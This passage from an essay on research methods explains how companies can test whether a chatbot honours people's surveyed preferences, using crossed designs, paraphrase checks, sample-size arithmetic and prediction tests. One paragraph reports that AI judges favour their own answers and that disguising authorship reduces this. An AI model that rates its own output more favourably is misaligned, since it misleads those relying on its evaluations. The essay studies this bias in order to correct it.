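The original answers help a little. If people who wanted a straight answer were less likely to return, the company can give more weight to those who did return, so that they again count for a third of the total. This corrects for the loss of people with a particular opinion, but not for the loss of people who, like Ruth, asked for equal room and then disliked the result, because nothing in their original answers distinguishes them from those who were pleased.

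Peers drop out too, but mostly before they have seen any replies. People who decline an invitation to "a survey about technology" may be busier or less interested, but they can't be declining because they disliked how the company used their opinions. If the company shows both groups the same replies and 71% of the returning preference-givers approve, compared with 60% of the peers, the whole 11-point gap could be due to the preference-givers who didn't return.

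## Study designs that use both kinds of judge

Drop-out, pride and politeness could each explain why the people a company consulted approve of its chatbot more than their peers do. The chatbot may also suit them better. A study can begin to separate these explanations by having both groups judge a second output that the consultation did not influence.

### A crossed design

The company draws people at random and randomly chooses which of them to survey. It pairs Ruth with Omar and surveys only Ruth. Because this choice is random, the two groups differ, on average, only in whether they gave their preferences.

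The chatbot then answers the same question about rent caps twice. The company gives it Ruth's survey answer for one reply. The other reply is a control output, which the same chatbot writes without her answer. Ruth and Omar each rate both replies from 0 to 10 by their own preferences, in random order, without knowing which is which. The company does the same with every other pair. Suppose these are the average ratings:

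| Judges | Reply that used the survey answer | Control output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-givers | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Fresh evaluators | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A study without the control output would find only the gap of 0.9. People like Ruth also rate the control, which used none of the survey answers, 0.4 higher than people like Omar do. This 0.4 is general leniency, which might come from courtesy or goodwill at having been asked. The other 0.5 is specific to replies that used the survey answers. People like Omar also prefer those replies to the control, by 0.3, so part of the improvement is visible to people who had no input into them.

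The subtraction assumes that leniency adds the same number of points to every reply. If it adds the same percentage instead, the specific part is 0.48 rather than 0.5, which hardly matters. But the students who made their own T-shirts overvalued the attractive design much more than the plain one. If leniency grows that fast with quality, some of the 0.5 is leniency too.

The judges must not know which reply used the survey answer, because the label alone can change how people respond. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, 102 adults received painful heat on the forearm while a sham machine supposedly relieved it. Those told that the machine was personalised to their genetics and physiology reported more relief than those told only that it worked in general. Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*,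 found that merely making booklets seem personalised led smokers to rate them more highly.

Hiding the label doesn't remove pride, though. If Ruth assumes both replies drew on her answer, pride will raise both ratings, and the 0.4 will include that increase.

The control reply also has to be as detailed as the other reply, and a chatbot may write a fuller answer after reading anyone's views. The company can therefore base the control on another person's survey answer. In a similar comparison, He and colleagues gave an AI judge either a person's own past judgements or somebody else's. On harmlessness, with one example, the judge was about as accurate using the person's own judgement (44.3%) as using someone else's (44.5%). With eight examples, its accuracy was 50.1% using the person's own judgements and 46.0% using other people's. An advantage that grows with the amount of personal information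 is good evidence that the information is responsible, although on helpfulness the advantage stayed at about four points however many examples the judge had.

### Separating recognition from private knowledge

The 0.5 may partly reflect good reasons for Ruth to prefer the reply that used her answer. That reply may treat both sides with respect, which is what she meant by "equal room", though Omar has no way of knowing that. It may also just suit her taste. But she may also have liked it because she recognised her own phrase.

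Adding a paraphrase of each reply can separate these. Suppose the preference-givers' average rating falls from 7.4 for the original replies to 7.1 for the paraphrases, while the fresh evaluators' average falls from 6.5 to 6.4. The fresh evaluators had no phrases of their own to recognise, so their drop of 0.1 suggests that the paraphrases are slightly worse. The preference-givers' average fell by 0.3, and the additional 0.2 is the effect of recognising their own words. The remaining 0.3 of the original 0.5 is due to private knowledge and taste.

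*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) applied the same logic to AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Replacing some words with synonyms reduced this preference. To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, the researchers had other models judge the same pairs. The change affected all the judges significantly more when the altered answer was their own, so most of the effect came from making their own answers harder to recognise. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on people who supplied preferences.

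If Ruth made an unusual suggestion, she'll recognise it even when it's paraphrased, and the 0.3 will still include her pride in it. After collecting the ratings, the company can ask people which reply they think used their answer. If those who guess wrong show the same preference as those who guess right, recognition is unlikely to explain the preference.

### Asking the survey question again

Ruth's rating can also be low because she has changed her mind. The company should ask her the original survey question again just before showing her the replies.

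Suppose 500 preference-givers take part and 100 of them reject the reply that was based on their first answer. Of the 400 who repeat that answer, 40 (10%) reject the reply. Of the 100 whose answer has changed, 60 reject it. If this second group had also rejected it at a 10% rate, it would have added only 10 rejections, for a total of 50. So about half of the rejections are associated with a changed answer, and the rest suggest that the reply itself failed. The changed answers include random inconsistency as well as real changes of mind, so the company also needs to ask some people twice within a few days to estimate the inconsistency.

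Fresh evaluators should answer the question too. Both groups will then have thought about the subject, and the company can look separately at pairs in which the preference-giver and the fresh evaluator want the same thing. If the 0.5 difference is smaller in those pairs, the reduction shows how much of it arose because the reply suited the preference-givers' stated wishes.

Repeating the question reminds Ruth of the survey, so she may judge the reply by what she has just written instead of by how much she likes it. The company can check for this by repeating the question to only a random half of the people.

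### How many people each addition needs

The 0.5 is a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Interactions are hard to measure because the random error in all four averages adds up. Gelman (2023) works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose N people each give one rating, the ratings are divided equally among the four combinations of judge and reply, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error is then 2σ/√N for the average difference between the two replies and 4σ/√N for the interaction.

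The figure in Gelman's title, 16 times the sample size, applies when the interaction is half the size of the average difference. In the company's example, the interaction (0.5) is nearly as large as the average difference (0.55), so detecting it takes about five times as many people as detecting the average difference.

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 times its standard error. If σ is 2 points, detecting the 0.5-point effect with one rating per person takes about 2,000 people. If each person rates both replies and the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 500 people are enough. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that 159 psychology studies had a median chance of 18% of detecting an interaction of typical size. In its simulations, putting each participant in more than one condition raised that chance by 75%.

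Preference-givers can also rate replies based on one another's preferences. Ruth, for example, rates a reply based on her own survey answer and a reply based on another participant's, and that participant rates the same two replies. Each reply then gets one rating from the person whose answer it was based on and one from someone else. This design needs the fewest people, but it can't measure whether being consulted makes people more lenient in general, because everyone in the study has been consulted.

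| Design | Effect to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each person rates one reply | 0.5 | about 2,000 |
| Each person rates both replies | 0.5 | about 500 |
| Preference-givers rate one another's replies | 0.5 | about 125 |
| Each person rates an original reply and, on another question, a paraphrase | 0.2 | about 3,100 |

The paraphrase test is the expensive one because the recognition effect in the example is so small. The test is also limited by the number of people the company surveyed, which was only 500. With all 500 and the same number of peers, the company's estimate of the 0.2 effect would have a margin of error of 0.25. Hiring an unlimited number of peers would reduce the margin only to 0.18.

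Making ratings more reliable helps more, and *In Search of the Lost Interaction* recommends it when a study would otherwise need too many people. If everyone rated four originals and four paraphrases, the number of people needed could fall from 3,100 to about 800, provided their reactions to individual replies vary mostly at random. But people would tire and might start to notice their own phrases.

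Asking the survey question again requires no extra participants, but it splits the preference-givers into smaller groups. With only 100 people whose answers changed, the estimate that 60% of them reject the reply has a margin of error of about 10 points.

A small study can easily mislead. With 50 people in each group, preference-givers might favour the reply that used their answers by 0.8, and fresh evaluators might favour it by 0.3. The difference between the groups would be 0.5, with a margin of error of nearly 0.8, so they might not differ at all. But the company might still conclude that only preference-givers see an improvement, because only their result would be statistically significant. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, researchers make this mistake very often. Gelman adds that when a study has only a 10% chance of detecting an effect, its significant results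 exaggerate the effect more than threefold on average.

### Predicting choices instead of asking for approval

Ratings also don't always reflect what an output does to people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted its advice to a person's context changed the decisions people made, but had no detectable effect on how they rated the quality of its responses or on six other ratings of the AI.

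In a different kind of study, researchers use what a person said to predict their choices in new cases, then compare the predictions with the person's actual choices. Nobody judges whether an output honours anyone's wishes, so Ruth has no statement to agree with and no reply in which to recognise her own words.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes about which articles they liked to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants described their preferences in a paragraph or labelled examples. Everyone then answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 separately estimated the chance that they would say yes. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if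 the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

GPT-4's predictions were generally better after it had questioned people than before. In 6 of 10 comparisons, they were also better than predictions based on paragraphs people wrote themselves, though many of the differences were too small to be conclusive with 20 to 30 people per method. The questioning did not seem to change what people wanted, since their later answers resembled those of people who had only written a paragraph.

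One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A stand-in following the written rule would have rejected it. The participant could have approved a summary of the rule without noticing that it was wrong, but judging a new address exposed the mistake.

Later work shows how demanding this test is. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then asked them to respond to 25 moral dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the other participants' most common answer would have got 40.7% right.

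Park and colleagues' newer model, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did much better on survey questions. It got 72.8% right, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, so it had learned something about individuals. But people's interviews and survey answers didn't help it predict how they would play games for real money. Knowing someone's attitudes may not be enough to predict how they will trade one value against another.

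The comparison with the most common answer is essential. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed four public datasets and found that much of the accuracy in such studies comes from predicting the average answer to each question. The paper also divided people's stable differences from the average into a general tendency, such as always giving high ratings, and differences specific to particular questions. The question-specific part was about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency, so knowing that Ruth is a harsh judge does little to help predict what she thinks of rent caps.

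Fish and colleagues used a model to predict people's ratings of statements about abortion, and it put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. It could have done this by learning which statements were popular or which people tended to give high ratings. To check for these shortcuts, the researchers also tested it on pairs of ratings of the same statement, where it got 83.3% right, and on pairs from the same person, where it got 87.4% right.

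A wrong prediction may come from the predictor or from the record it used. Su and colleagues had another AI model examine 453 of GPT-5's errors, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. This reviewer knew the right answers, which made its judgement less reliable. It found useful evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and only 15% of the wrong ones. When the same model looked for evidence without knowing the answers, GPT-5 was about equally accurate whether or not the model found any. The company should therefore have someone decide whether Ruth's survey answer settles a new case before that person learns what she chose.

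The company could show Ruth pairs of replies to ten new political questions, one from the chatbot given her survey answer and one from the chatbot given the most common answer. If she chose the reply based on her own answer more than half the time, that answer would have helped. The test works only for people whose answer differed from the most common one, because otherwise the two replies would be the same.

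Good predictions don't guarantee good replies, however. A chatbot could know that Ruth prefers balance and still write two dull paragraphs.

### Matching the judge to the purpose

Each purpose needs its own judge and its own question.

| Purpose | Judge | Question | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking fidelity | Several stand-ins with the survey answer in front of them | "Which reply better follows what this person wrote?" | Stand-ins don't know what an ambiguous phrase meant |
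| Personal satisfaction | The preference-giver | "Which reply would you rather get today?" | People may favour their own wording, and dissatisfied people may not return |
| Public legitimacy | A new random sample of peers | "Is it acceptable or unacceptable for a chatbot that everyone uses to answer this way?" | People who decline to take part may think differently |
| Comparing two models | Preference-givers, on their own requests | "Which reply does more of what you needed?" | People may overlook factual errors |

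The stand-ins' own opinions of balanced replies are irrelevant to fidelity, so the question mentions only what the person wrote. The company could also show stand-ins one reply and four survey answers and ask which answer led to the reply. In *PosterMate* (2025), 100 people tried to match changes in a poster's text to the AI persona whose feedback had led to them. On average, 52.1% chose correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For the themes that personas had recommended, the figure was only 21.9%. If stand-ins can match a reply to Ruth's answer, then her answer visibly affected the reply, but the reply may still not have done what she wanted.

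When the company compares two models that both used Ruth's answer, general leniency affects both scores and cancels out. Studies can also use a smaller sample when people judge their own requests than when strangers do, as in Google's experiments. Someone other than the person who made the request should still check the facts.

Legitimacy is the only purpose that requires an absolute verdict on each reply, because the public might reject both replies in a pair. Such questions invite acquiescence, which researchers can measure by reversing the wording for half of the sample. A scale with more favourable levels also helps when most people are mildly favourable. Fish and colleagues' scale, for example, had three levels above "well", so that people could distinguish a statement they broadly accepted from one that matched their view in detail.

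If the company uses AI models in place of a public sample, it must also decide whether to judge them by how well they predict individuals' answers or the overall distribution. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that such changes can make the overall distribution less accurate. Suppose 60% of people want equal room and a model can't tell which people they are. If it predicts "equal room" for everybody, it is right about 60% of individuals but wrongly implies that everyone agrees. If it predicts "equal room" for a random 60%, it matches the national split but is right about only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²). The first approach would be better for standing in for Ruth, while the second would give a better estimate of public opinion.

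### Cost and privacy

These studies could be cheap enough for a company to run as a routine check. Li and colleagues paid people about $12 an hour. At that rate, payments would come to about $2,000 for a 20-minute crossed study with 500 people, and about $12,400 for the full paraphrase test with 3,100 people. Even with staff time added, the total would be far below the cost of the French assembly. A company could also run the paraphrase test once for each type of output, rather than in every study, and repeat it when the type changes.

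Privacy is a more serious objection. A stand-in has to read Ruth's survey answer, which might mention her rent or her quarrels with her brother, while peers don't need to read anything about her. Li and colleagues warn that even small amounts of information can reveal more about people than they meant to disclose.

Su and colleagues' interviews show that a longer record can reveal more about someone without helping the stand-in. When the interviewer's follow-up questions were added, GPT-5 could identify the personality type of 54% of people in two guesses, up from 33%, but its predictions of their choices hardly improved. So the company should give stand-ins only the answers that bear on the output they are judging. Su and colleagues published interviews only from people who had agreed, and first removed or generalised names, employers, places and dates. Ruth should likewise know before she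 answers the survey that a stranger or an AI model may read what she writes. Some people may then say less, which would make fidelity harder to judge.

### The right to a final word

Another objection is that Ruth should decide whether the company has honoured her wishes, even if her verdict is biased. On this view, it is a mistake to treat her verdict as a faulty measurement, since the wishes are hers and a company that overrules her because strangers disagree is not honouring them. Similarly, election officials count people's votes without first testing them for bias.

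The argument is convincing when the output speaks for Ruth or affects only her. If the company publishes a summary under her name, she should be able to reject it for any reason, and if an AI agent makes choices on her behalf, she should be able to overrule it. Su and colleagues similarly advise, based on their results, against leaving such choices to an AI agent without checking with the person.

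Ruth's claim to judge the output is weaker when the output is a rule for everybody. She was one of 500, and the people who wanted a straight answer have as much right to be heard as she does. So do the millions whom the company never asked. If each of the 500 could veto the chatbot's rule, the company could never adopt one. Ruth knows best what she meant by "equal room", but that doesn't entitle her to decide the rule for the whole country on her own.

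Giving people the right to decide also doesn't make their decisions accurate measurements. Nearly all 500 people might approve a vague summary, and the company could then advertise their approval as proof that it had listened. The right to decide protects people only if they have the information to use it well. Before Ruth decides, the company should show her the original survey answer, the control output and what the stand-ins concluded. She would still be entitled to approve a reply that the stand-ins thought unfaithful, but the company should then publish both findings, because her approval doesn't change how well the reply matches what she wrote.

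Fish and colleagues suggest a way to give the whole group the final say. After an AI system has written a set of statements to represent participants' opinions, the participants could vote on those statements and on ones they wrote themselves. The organisers would adopt the AI's set only if it passed the researchers' test of fair representation when compared with the participants' own statements. If it failed, they could repeat the process or choose a fair set from all the statements put to the vote. The participants would then have real power over the result, but people outside the group would still need a separate way to object.
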